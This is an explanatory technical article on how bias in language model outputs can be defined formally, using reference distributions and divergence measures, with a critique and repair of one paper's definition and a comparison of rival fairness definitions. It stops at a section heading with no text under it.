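# Formal definitions of bias in language model outputs, and how bias differs from hallucination and random error

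## Model outputs as probabilities, and three senses of bias

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply. People often call the replies biased, by which they may mean that stories about engineers nearly always feature men, or that answers to political questions favour one party. The same discussions also cover hallucination, where the output states something false or unsupported as fact, and random error, where answers vary between runs for no reason connected with the question. To tell these faults apart, many researchers look at both the reply and the probabilities the model used to generate it. They call a model biased when its probabilities deviate systematically from a reference, which is the set of probabilities it ought to have. Somebody has to choose that reference, and "bias" also has older meanings unrelated to language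 models.

### From prompt to answer

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, built to approximate the distribution of some real language. In practice the model works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The software then draws one token at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, which *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) gives in this form:

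p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | w₁, x) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, x)

Here x is the prompt and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens. Nobody can tabulate this distribution, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs of 20 tokens.

Questions about bias usually concern the answer a model gives rather than its exact wording, and many different texts can give the same answer. The probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, written p(y|x), is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that amount to y. The full set of these probabilities is the model's output distribution. Suppose that when users ask for a story about an engineer, a model makes the engineer a woman in 10% of stories and a man in the rest. The stories may all be worded differently, but if y records only the engineer's gender, the output distribution has just two entries, 0.10 and 0.90.

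Deciding which texts count as which answer can change the result. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the finances of a borrower who was medium-risk under the rules in the prompt. One version of the prompt asked for a classification followed by an explanation. Some replies opened with "High risk", worked through the arithmetic and ended with "Medium risk". Those replies are wrong if scored by their opening line, but every reply to that prompt is right if scored by its final answer.

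Replies that fit no category also need a rule. *Sample What You Say* (2026), a paper on training models to sample from the distributions they state, uses a strict parser that rejects "The outcome is 3" where it expects a bare number. Its evaluation leaves such replies out of the estimated distribution and reports their rate separately. For open-ended text, there is no agreed rule. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models, and one wondered whether stories with different plots are similar if they all star a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

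### One draw and many

Each reply is a single draw from the output distribution. In the invented example, the model writes about a male engineer nine times out of ten. A model that split its engineers equally would do so half the time, so one such story is only weak evidence of which model wrote it. Ten stories give much stronger evidence, because the chance that all ten feature men is about 35% for the first model and about 0.1% for the second.

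A researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues ran into this problem while revising prompts: an output from one model could just as well have come from another. A single output can also hide a strong leaning. When Reif and colleagues repeatedly requested a short biography of a made-up historical figure, most of the characters were named Elara, but someone who read only one of the biographies would have noticed nothing odd.

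Researchers therefore estimate p(y|x) by running a prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked one Gemini model for the best music album ever 50 times, using a fresh session each time and allowing only one album in the answer. At a temperature of 0.8, *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of the replies and *Abbey Road* 10%. Temperature is a setting that controls how far sampling spreads beyond the most likely tokens. At 2.0, the split was 82% to 18%. When the question allowed a ranked list, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* ranked first. The output distribution thus depends on the model, the prompt and the settings.

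No fixed number of runs is enough to estimate every such distribution. For the original question, increasing the runs from 50 to 300 still produced only two albums. When the prompt also mentioned that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the same increase raised the number of different albums from seven to eleven.

The probabilities a model states can differ from how often it produces each output, so asking for them can't replace counting the outputs. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, prompted Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to produce a 1 with a given probability and a 0 otherwise. They collected 100 replies for each of 101 probabilities between 0 and 1. On average, the frequency of 1s differed from the requested probability by 25 percentage points, or by 12 when the prompt stated the probability of both outcomes. Yet the model was fairly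 good at judging whether a given set of flips fitted a given probability.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar split in instruction-tuned models. Over repeated runs, the models collapsed onto a single output, even at other temperatures. Asking them directly to describe the distribution of answers more than halved the error against human survey data. A model's description of a distribution can differ greatly from the distribution of its outputs over many runs, which is what p(y|x) refers to.

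### Distances between distributions

To call 10% too low, one needs something to compare it with. Write q(y|x) for a reference distribution, the probabilities that count as unbiased for the purpose at hand. A divergence is a number that says how far apart p and q are, and it is zero when they are the same. The plainest is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

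TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y|x) − q(y|x)|

The sum runs over all answers y. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Suppose the reference for the invented engineer gives women and men equal shares. The model gives women 10% and men 90%, so each share differs from the reference by 0.40, and the distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.40. With only two answers, the two differences are always equal, so the distance equals either one. Xiao and colleagues use this shortcut for their coin flips. A distance of 0.40 means that the engineer would have to change gender in 40 of every 100 stories to match the reference. The distance is the same whichever gender is overrepresented, so a model with 90% women would also score 0.40.

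*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses this distance as a bias score. Its test sets contain equal numbers of questions for each correct answer, so the reference is an even split. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training scored 0.41, almost the same as the engineer's figure, so one of the two words made up about 91% of its answers. Bhatt and Ivanova then estimated the model's average preference for each word on a small balanced sample and subtracted it. The score fell to about 0.01, and accuracy rose from 59% to 88%.

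Part of any measured distance is noise. Even a model that perfectly matches an equal-shares reference will seldom produce exactly 25 women in 50 stories, so chance alone gives an average distance of about 0.06. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit method for image generators, estimates this noise by repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the same model's outputs. It then subtracts the average distance between the two samples in each pair from the raw score.

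The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares probabilities by their ratios:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the model gives, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ, so the order of the two distributions matters. The divergence is infinite if the model gives an answer to which the reference assigns zero probability. This makes it awkward to estimate from small samples, in which rare answers often have a count of zero.

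The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It takes the midpoint of the two distributions, m = ½(p + q), and averages the divergence of each from that midpoint:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is always between 0 and 1. Garcia-Lorite and Merino report it alongside total variation, and they warn that the size of a change in a model's answers does not show whether the change is desirable.

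### Senses of the word "bias"

In its oldest sense, a bias is a slant, and the word implies no judgement. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it to Old French and then to the game of bowls, where players used it for the lopsided weight that makes a ball curve. Resnik notes that biases of this kind are everywhere and that learning depends on them. The run of characters named Elara is one example. Another comes from the album test, where *Abbey Road* became the most common answer at a temperature of 0.8 when the prompt described the user as American. The total variation distance from the original answers was 0.54, more than in the engineer example, but the change did not obviously leave anyone worse off.

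Statisticians mean something narrower. They estimate an unknown quantity θ from data by some procedure, the estimator θ̂, and the bias of the procedure is the gap between its average result and the true value:

bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

E stands for the average over all possible samples. A single wrong estimate is not evidence of bias in this sense, and an estimator can have zero bias while missing the true value every time, as long as its errors average to zero. The definition applies only where there is a true value. A request for fiction has none, but if someone used the invented model's stories to estimate the share of women among real engineers, the 10% figure could be compared with the real share.

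Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) introduced "bias" to the study of computer systems as a term of moral criticism. Their definition, quoted in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination* (Yun, Wagner and Heilinger, 2024), covers systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. It excludes a one-off fault that denies a single applicant a loan, however unfair, because the fault is not systematic. It also excludes systematic differences that have a good reason behind them, since these are not unfair.

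Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that prioritizes older adults and young children for flu shots because they are probably more vulnerable to flu. They call this a beneficial age bias. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, it is not a bias, because it is not unfair. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether to call it biased.

The same confusion arises with measurements. In Bhatt and Ivanova's yes-or-no questions, the preference for one word is a leaning that makes answers wrong but isn't unfair to any group of people. The invented engineer stories show a leaning of nearly the same size, but whether they are also unfair to women is a moral question that can't be answered by measuring a divergence.

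### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, give an account of bias that covers most of these meanings. They define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind. An estimator's bias is then a deviation from the true value, and unfair treatment is a deviation from a moral norm.

So the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* gives the example of aerospace engineering, which was 7.8% female in the US labour statistics of the time. That is a statistical bias relative to the whole population. It may be a reason to look for a moral wrong, but it does not establish one without a moral standard and further facts. If the invented stories were about aerospace engineers, the model's 10% would be about two percentage points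 above the labour statistic and 40 below an equal share.

Standards can also conflict, so that removing one bias creates another. Danks and London describe a prediction system for allocating health care, whose developers do not want it to preserve existing injustice. They might deliberately train it on data that show a fairer distribution than the real one, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. A legal standard can force a similar choice by forbidding the use of information that would make predictions more accurate. Even within statistics, people sometimes choose a biased estimator because its results vary less from sample to sample.

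A claim of bias is therefore incomplete without a stated standard. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Bias to Positionality* by saying that the word always carries a silent "relative to". They also argue that nothing supplies the standard in the general use of language models, and that researchers would do better to ask what position a model's text comes from. The objection has force for poems or essays, where readers may value a departure from neutrality. It seems weaker for choices that can be counted over many runs, such as an engineer's gender, because any proposed reference at least gives a definite result. In that setting, the reference distribution q(y|x) serves as Danks and London's standard, and a formal definition of bias from 2025 includes it.

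Much of the research does not state its standard. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, drawn from ten years of publications by the Association for Computational Linguistics and three other major venues. They found that 155 of the papers (82%) gave no working definition of bias and 34 gave an explicit one. They did not count a formula as a working definition. Of the 155 papers, 94 treated bias purely as a mathematical quantity and 61 offered only examples, so about half of all the papers had a metric but did not explain in words what it should capture.

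The review covers biases that concern human identity or slants of opinion and leaves out technical ones, such as a preference for answers in a certain position. In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues found similar vagueness in 146 papers and urged researchers to say what they meant by bias. Ghosh and Wilson found only three later papers that cited this advice when defining the term.

A formula for measuring bias contains a standard even without a stated definition of bias. Ghosh and Wilson quote a metric from Ghate, Choudhry and Bannihatti Kumar (2024), who measure gender bias in a set of images as the normalized absolute difference between the counts for each gender. That score is zero only when the counts are equal, so the metric uses equal shares as its standard. With the total as the divisor, 90 male engineers and 10 female ones would score 0.80, twice the total variation distance from equal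 shares. A researcher who took labour statistics as the standard would need a different formula, and might well also call the result gender bias.

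## The definition of bias as systematic deviation from a reference distribution

AMBEDKAR, a September 2025 paper on a method for reducing caste and religious bias in language model outputs, formally defines bias as a "systematic, non-random deviation of model outputs from a reference distribution". The reference distribution represents responses that are intended, justifiable or fair by some norm. The deviation must also result from artifacts of the training data, the model's architecture or the way the model's outputs are sampled.

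Their formula calls a model biased if there is a set of prompts S for which

D_f(y | x ∈ S) ≠ D_Y*(y | x ∈ S)

and the difference is structured and replicable. D_f is the distribution of the model's outputs, Y* is the set of normatively appropriate outputs, and D_Y* is the distribution of appropriate outputs. With p for the model and q for the reference, the inequality becomes p(y|S) ≠ q(y|S). The idea is sound, but nobody could apply the formula as it stands.

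### Conditions and norms

The definition compares the two distributions under a condition, the set S. This might contain every request for a story about an engineer, or every prompt in Hindi. Conditions matter because a model may match the reference in stories about nurses and miss it badly in stories about engineers. When S contains many prompts, the model's distribution for the whole set is an average:

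p(y|S) = Σ P(x|S) p(y|x)

The sum runs over the prompts x in S, and P(x|S) is prompt x's share of S. The developers include a distribution of prompts in their set-up, which would supply these shares, but they do not specify whose prompts it should describe.

The definition also makes bias relative to a norm, as Danks and London's account does. AMBEDKAR takes its norm from the equality articles of the Indian Constitution, but the formula would work the same way with any other norm.

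### Every model deviates somewhere

Read literally, the inequality holds for practically every model. S may be any set of prompts, including a set with only one member, so a model is biased if it departs from the reference on a single prompt. A model is unbiased only if it matches the reference exactly on every possible prompt. In that case it also matches on every set of prompts, because averages of equal distributions are equal.

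Models deviate from the reference distribution even when the reference is undisputed. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose at random among equivalent options in 200 tasks. With K options, each should have a probability of 1/K. They ran every task 50 times per model at a temperature of 1, and all seven deviated from this uniform distribution. On the English text tasks, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, in natural logarithms, ranged from 0.354 for Kimi K2.5 to 1.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A perfectly random chooser with four options would average only about 0.03 over 50 runs.

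Even copies of the same model can produce different output distributions. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. They tested samples from each service against samples from the released weights and found that the output distributions differed in 11 cases. A provider can cause such a difference by storing the weights at lower precision to save money. In another experiment, they trained a Llama model a little further on computer code, which changed its continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect.

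Some tests of this kind will detect any difference, however small, given enough samples. A statistically significant result therefore does not show whether a deviation is large enough to matter. Judging that requires a tolerance, a size below which deviations do not count.

Research on fair prediction already has definitions with a tolerance and a fixed list of groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) requires a predictor to be calibrated to within a tolerance α on every group in a stated collection. When a calibrated predictor gives an event a 70% chance, the event happens about 70% of the time. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) sets out a weaker requirement, that predictions be unbiased to within α on each group. Both requirements compare predictions with true outcomes. A request for fiction has no true outcome, but the same form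 works for language models if a reference distribution replaces the outcomes.

### Acceptable answers and their proportions

Another gap in the formula is that the set Y* defines which outputs are acceptable but not how often each should appear. If stories about female engineers and stories about male engineers are both acceptable, the hypothetical model that writes about women 10% of the time never produces an unacceptable story, and neither would a model that wrote only about men.

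The set Y* requires only that the model give no probability to outputs outside it. The total variation distance between p and the nearest distribution confined to Y* equals the probability that p gives to outputs outside Y*, which is zero for the engineer stories.

A set of acceptable answers determines a distribution only if it has one member, as when a question has a single correct answer. If it has more, someone has to choose the proportions. Equal proportions depend on how the answers are counted. If the categories are female and male engineers, women get half the probability, but if non-binary engineers are added as a third category, women get a third. If every acceptable text had the same probability, the split would depend on how many texts of each kind exist.

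*Prejudice and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by adding the rule that, when the context carries no information about an attribute, an unbiased model gives every value of it the same probability. Each of two genders, for example, gets 0.5. Other rules are possible, but the definition needs q to be a full distribution. The AMBEDKAR developers' wording implies that it is, but their formula does not ensure it.

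### Which deviations count as replicable

The developers use the words "structured and replicable" to separate bias from chance, but they define neither term. A deviation might recur when someone reruns the same prompt, rewords it, or changes the task, and it can recur in one of these cases but not in another.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotype statements, using five wordings of the same question at a temperature of zero. The answer changed at least once across the wordings in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs. In a subset of 320 pairs, the answer changed in 6.3% of cases when the same prompt was run three times, compared with an average of 10.5% when three different wordings were used. Each model's rate of endorsing stereotypes also varied by 5 to 14 percentage points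 across the five wordings, although the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

An answer can stay the same across repeated runs and still depend on the prompt's phrasing. To distinguish systematic preferences from noise, Zheng and colleagues propose an index equal to the share of the most frequent option minus 1/K, where K is the number of options. By itself, the index covers only repeats of one prompt. It also doesn't average zero under pure chance, since choosing uniformly at random among four options would give an average of about 0.07 with 50 runs.

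Some biases largely persist when the prompt is reworded. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports tests in which two models rated 500 places on qualities such as the intelligence of the residents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna tended to give lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality. The pattern persisted with a new preamble, paraphrased questions and a coarser scale, but not when the researchers reversed the scale so that 0 meant the highest level. The AMBEDKAR definition doesn't specify how many variants a bias must persist across to count as replicable, so it doesn't settle whether this one qualifies.

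An average over variants of a question is also meaningful only if the variants are equivalent. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) describes three versions of a question about social attitudes, whose results correlated at only 0.18 to 0.47 in a check on 15 items. One version asked what proportion of people held a view, another how prevalent the view was in public discussion, and the third about endorsement of it, so the low correlations did not mean that the model was answering at random. An average over the three would mix answers to different questions.

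Small additions to a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to the fact that it was a test. A prompt that mentions gender is therefore a poor substitute for one that does not, even if the task is otherwise the same.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) creates variants of each prompt by dividing it into a header, instructions, the task itself and a footer. Different phrasings and two orderings of these parts yield 54 versions of every prompt. The paper warns that paraphrases written by a language model could introduce that model's own biases. Because the scheme requires running 54 times as many prompts, the researchers applied it to only three models.

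### Causes

The developers' verbal definition restricts bias to deviations that come from artifacts of training data, architecture or inference, but their formula does not. Suppose two models each make the engineer a woman in 10% of stories, one because of its training data and the other because the company that runs it added a hidden instruction to prefer male engineers. Only the first model clearly meets the causal requirement, since an instruction is part of the prompt. Someone who could only sample the outputs would therefore be unable to tell whether either model was biased under the verbal definition.

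The word "artifact" adds to the difficulty. Everything a model writes depends on its data, architecture and sampling, so the requirement excludes very little if "artifact" is read broadly. If an artifact has to be a fault, we need a standard for faults in the data before we can judge the outputs.

The causes of a bias matter to anyone who wants to remove it, but they can be studied separately with the same measure of deviation. Suppose women make up 20% of the engineers in the training stories. Relative to equal shares, the data deviate by 0.30 and the model by 0.40, so the model has added 0.10 to the skew of its data. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) proposes measurements of this kind to find out how much bias comes from data selection, how much from labelling and how much from training.

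### A repaired definition

A workable version drops the causal requirement and replaces "structured and replicable" with an average. For each prompt x, one first lists equivalent wordings and takes the mean of the model's distributions over them:

p̄(y|x) = mean of p(y|w) over all wordings w equivalent to x

The probabilities p(y|w) come from repeated runs. One then averages over the prompts in each condition, as before, to get p̄(y|S), and averages the reference with the same weights to get q(y|S). A model is biased relative to q if

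TV(p̄(y|S), q(y|S)) > ε for at least one S in C

where C is a list of conditions and ε is a tolerance, both declared before the test. With equal shares as the reference and a tolerance of 0.10, the invented engineer model is biased, since its distance is 0.40, provided that the 10% holds as an average over equivalent wordings. A model with 45% women would have a distance of 0.05 and pass.

The tolerance is a judgment about how much deviation is acceptable in a given use, but once it is set, evaluators can calculate how many runs they need. With 50 stories and a tolerance of 0.05, a model that wrote about women exactly half the time would fail by chance in about 48% of tests. With 1,000 stories, the figure is about 0.1%. Testing more conditions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent conditions had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unbiased model would fail at least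 one of them 64% of the time.

Averaging over wordings can be done without more runs. Gan and colleagues calculated each model's average rate of endorsing stereotypes over 360 prompt templates, then estimated that rate from only 200 responses. The estimate was off by an average of 10.63 percentage points when all 200 responses came from one template, but by 1.86 points when they were drawn at random from all the templates and statements. The rate they estimated is the model's own average behaviour, which corresponds to p̄, so the result applies to measuring a model and not to choosing q.

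The same experiments suggest that task format should be treated as a condition rather than as a wording. Gan and colleagues put the 200 statements into four formats modelled on well-known bias tests. In 9 of the 28 pairs of models, the order of the two models changed with the format. Averaging over formats would give a single ranking but hide that it does not hold in every format.

### What pooling can hide

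An average over different conditions can make a biased model look unbiased. Suppose another invented model makes the engineer a woman in 30% of its English stories and 70% of its Spanish ones, and the reference is equal shares of women and men. The distance is 0.20 in each language. If half the stories are in each language, women make up 50% of the engineers overall, and the pooled distance is zero. The pooled distance also depends on how many requests come in each language. If three quarters came in English, women would make up 40% of the engineers and the distance would be 0.10, even though the model had not changed.

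Models can behave very differently in different languages. When Zheng and colleagues translated their random-choice tasks into Chinese, Kimi K2.5's average divergence on the text tasks rose from 0.354 to 0.962.

Liu and colleagues measure risk in each context before averaging, so that opposite biases don't cancel. For each gender, they divide the model's probability by the unbiased probability and subtract 1. The largest positive result is the risk in that context. In the two-language example, the model gives men a probability of 0.70 in English, so the risk is 0.70/0.50 − 1 = 0.40. The model favors women by the same amount in Spanish, so the average risk is also 0.40. Averaging each gender's results across the two languages first would cancel the positive and negative values and give a risk of zero. Liu and colleagues call the risk that remains after this cancelling "prejudice" and the part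 that cancels "volatility".

They applied this to 12 older models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2, using contexts drawn from Wikipedia sentences about people's occupations. In most of the models, nearly all the risk was prejudice, so the deviations were usually in the same direction across contexts. The clearest exception was ALBERT, where volatility made up 23% of the total risk. Cancellation between opposite deviations was therefore a minor problem in that test, but its contexts were all similar English sentences.

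Splitting the results by language does not always reveal the problem. In the following invented figures for the share of women, every row and column averages 50%, but each combination of job and language is 20 points above or below 50%.

| | English | Spanish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Nurses | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both jobs | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A list of conditions containing only "English", "Spanish", "engineers" and "nurses" would miss all four deviations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for classifiers, which Kearns and colleagues named fairness gerrymandering. A classifier can be fair to each listed group and still be very unfair to subgroups that combine several attributes.

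Adding every combination to the list soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no features give 59,049 possible conditions, because a condition can require, exclude or ignore each feature. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that checking a classifier for this kind of unfairness is computationally hard when there are too many subgroups to check individually, although standard machine-learning methods often find violations in practice. A model that meets the repaired definition is therefore unbiased only for the conditions on the list.

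### The Identity Inference Rate

AMBEDKAR does not measure bias by its own definition. Its metric, the Identity Inference Rate, uses real sentences, mostly from Indian news, that mention a religious or caste group. The test masks the group's name and asks a model to fill the gap, either directly or while rewriting the passage. The rate is the percentage of cases in which the model restores the original name, so a correct answer counts as bias and a wrong one does not.

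The developers reason that a model which keeps linking a group with stereotyped contexts has absorbed the link from its training data. This is plausible for some test sentences, but others contain enough context to identify the group. In one, a man predicts that Punjab will become a "[masked] state" called Khalistan, and OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in "Sikh". Khalistan is the state that Sikh separatists want to create, so the model may have drawn on this fact rather than on a stereotype.

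The metric can also miss a stereotype. Another sentence reports that a suspect was arrested after a market bombing and gives no real clue to the suspect's religion. GPT-4o answered "Muslim". If the original sentence had named a Hindu suspect, this answer would have counted as unbiased.

The metric does not use a reference distribution. If y₀ is the name in the original sentence x, the expected score for that sentence is p(y₀|x). The total variation distance between the model's distribution and a reference that always gives y₀ is 1 − p(y₀|x). So if the original text were the reference, the bias score would be highest exactly when the model matched it.

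The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose a test has equal numbers of sentences about six religions, with no clues to the answer, and the reference gives each religion the same probability. A model that always answers "Muslim" and a model that guesses evenly would both restore about one name in six, for an Identity Inference Rate of about 17%. But the first model is 0.83 from the reference, while the second matches it. The developers also compare rates between groups, which would reveal the first model's skew. But a higher rate for one group may only mean that the sentences about it contain more clues.

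AMBEDKAR's full method favours words whose probabilities stay stable when the software swaps terms in the context. In one set of tests, it cut the average rate at which the model restored the original names from 75% to 24% for religion, but the outputs may not have moved closer to a fair distribution. In an example that AMBEDKAR presents as ideal, the original sentence concerns Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy, who in some places are not allowed to ride a horse to a wedding. The new version refers to "certain community members", which scores as 0% bias but no longer tells readers who faces the restriction.

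To apply the corrected definition to such sentences, a researcher would keep only those whose context does not determine the group, specify a reference distribution for them, and compare it with the model's full distribution of guesses.

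## Rival definitions: stated associations, protected attributes and prior inclination

The repaired definition measures how far a model's average output distribution is from a declared reference. Other researchers define bias by the associations between a concept and social groups, by the effect of changing a protected attribute such as race or gender, or by how closely a model keeps to its prior inclination regardless of the prompt. The same model can be biased under one of these definitions and unbiased under another.

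### Divergence from stated associations

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang define social bias as the divergence of observed associations from reference associations. The associations are between a target concept, such as "scientist", and a set of social groups. Their framework, DivDist, has three steps:

1. Measure the strength of association between the concept and each group, which gives a list of numbers, s.
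2. Normalize s so that its entries add up to 1, which gives a distribution p over the groups.
3. Compute the divergence D(p, p₀), where p₀ is the reference distribution.

For text, the strength of association between a concept and a group is the number of three-sentence passages that mention the concept, contain a word from the group's list and contain no word from any other group's list. For word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, the strength is the cosine similarity between the concept's average embedding and the group's.

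DivDist's default divergence is twice the total variation distance. For the invented engineer stories, p is (0.10, 0.90), so the bias is 0.80 if the reference is equal shares and 0.20 if the reference is a set of training stories in which 20% of the engineers are women.

On this example, DivDist is almost the same as the repaired definition, but it has no tolerance and does not average over equivalent wordings. Its advantage is that researchers can apply the same three steps to associations in training data or in a model's internal representations, not only in its outputs.

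DivDist also exposes an assumption in older measures, which compared two groups by subtracting one strength of association from the other. If the strengths are x and y, with x the larger, those measures gave x − y. With equal shares as the reference, DivDist gives

|x/(x+y) − ½| + |y/(x+y) − ½| = (x − y)/(x + y)

Both scores are zero only when x equals y, so the older measures implicitly used equal shares as their reference. Bommasani and Liang describe the two scores as the same up to scaling, but the scaling factor varies by concept, which can reverse a ranking. If one job appears with men in 30 passages and women in 10, while another appears with men in 100 and women in 70, the differences are 20 and 30, but the DivDist scores are 0.50 and 0.18.

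Bommasani and Liang tested their measures against eight criteria that social scientists use to validate measurements. One criterion was whether bias in text predicts bias in employment. They measured the average bias of 104 professions in word embeddings trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century, and compared it with US labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.83 for gender and 0.84 for race. When they compared individual professions in recent data, the correlation for gender was 0.42, lower than the 0.63 for an older measure by Garg and colleagues. The evidence for DivDist is therefore stronger for historical trends than for differences between professions.

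One rival measure, by Manzini and colleagues, correlated at −0.65 with the historical gender trend. Bommasani and Liang traced the negative correlation to the measure's formula, which for two groups adds the associations when it should subtract them.

Bommasani and Liang also used DivDist to study GPT-2. The model's internal representations showed more gender bias than its training text, but 250,000 samples of its writing showed slightly less. Many researchers at the time expected training to amplify bias, and these results only partly supported that view. Some of the difference between the representations and the text may come from the change of method, because they measured the text by counting words and the representations with a trained classifier.

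### Changing a protected attribute

A different approach compares a model with itself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction about a person fair if its distribution would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, X is everything else observed about the person and Ŷ is the prediction. The subscript A←a′ means that A takes the value a′ and everything that A causes changes with it. The equation must hold for every outcome y and every possible value a′. Applying it requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what depends on what.

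Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they have no more accidents than anyone else. To put invented numbers on this, let the preference for red be X = A + U, where A is 1 for people of that race and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. The calculation for a driver with A = 1 and X = 3 goes as follows:

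1. Infer the unobserved factor from the evidence: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Set A to 0.
3. Recompute what depends on A: X = 0 + 2 = 2.

If the insurer charges X, the driver's price would have been 2 instead of 3 with a different race, so the price is unfair even though the insurer never looked at race. If the insurer charges X − A, the price is 2 in both cases, so the insurer has to use race to be fair.

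Researchers who test language models usually make a simpler change, replacing only the words that state the attribute. In the insurance example, this means changing the driver's race but not the car's color. The price X then passes the test because it stays at 3, while the price X − A fails because it rises from 2 to 3. The two versions of the counterfactual test therefore produce opposite results for each pricing rule.

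The text that remains after a swap can also reveal the original group. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) notes that models infer protected attributes from names, hobbies and other indirect clues. If a swap produces a prompt about a man who captained the women's hockey team, the output may change because the combination is odd.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, applied word swaps to the tone of generated text. They replaced names, occupations or countries in a prompt, sampled many continuations of each version and used a classifier to score how positive each continuation was, from 0 to 1. A model is fair under their definition if

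W₁(P_S(x), P_S(x̃)) < ε

where x̃ is the prompt after the swap, P_S is the distribution of sentiment scores and ε is a tolerance. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, has a simple meaning here. Pick a threshold between 0 and 1, find the share of continuations that score above it for each prompt, and take the difference between the shares. W₁ is the average of this difference over all thresholds.

For example, suppose every continuation about an accountant has a sentiment score of 0.4, while half of those about a baker score 0.4 and half score 0.8. The shares of continuations scoring above a threshold differ by 0.5 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8 and are equal elsewhere, so W₁ is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The total variation distance is 0.50. If the higher-scoring half had scored 0.41 instead of 0.8, the total variation distance would still be 0.50, but W₁ would be only 0.005. W₁ is therefore the better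 choice when answers lie on a scale. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 continuations from GPT-2 for each occupation and found a W₁ of 0.13, and the text about bakers was more positive.

A swap test requires a prompt that contains the attribute to be swapped. The hypothetical request for a story about an engineer mentions no gender, so an evaluator would have to add an attribute, such as the user's name, or treat the occupation as the attribute. If women made up 10% of the model's engineers and 90% of its nurses, swapping "engineer" for "nurse" would change the gender distribution by a total variation distance of 0.80.

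*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether context affects which group a model names, whereas the usual swap tests whether the group affects the rest of the text. It masks the religious or caste group, changes the context, for instance from "violent" to "peaceful", and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the probability of each candidate word changes. In one example, a model filled the gap with "Dalit" when the speaker felt discriminated against and with "Brahmin" when the speaker felt privileged.

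Their formula scores one word at a time. If the two contexts give a word probabilities p and p′, with midpoint m, its score is

½ p log₂(p/m) + ½ p′ log₂(p′/m)

A word whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.20 scores 0.075, while one whose probability falls from 0.03 to 0.01 scores about 0.004, although both lose two thirds of their probability. AMBEDKAR selects the word with the lowest score among the most likely candidates, so it favours words that were improbable in both contexts as well as words whose probability barely changed.

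### Swapped prompts in current models

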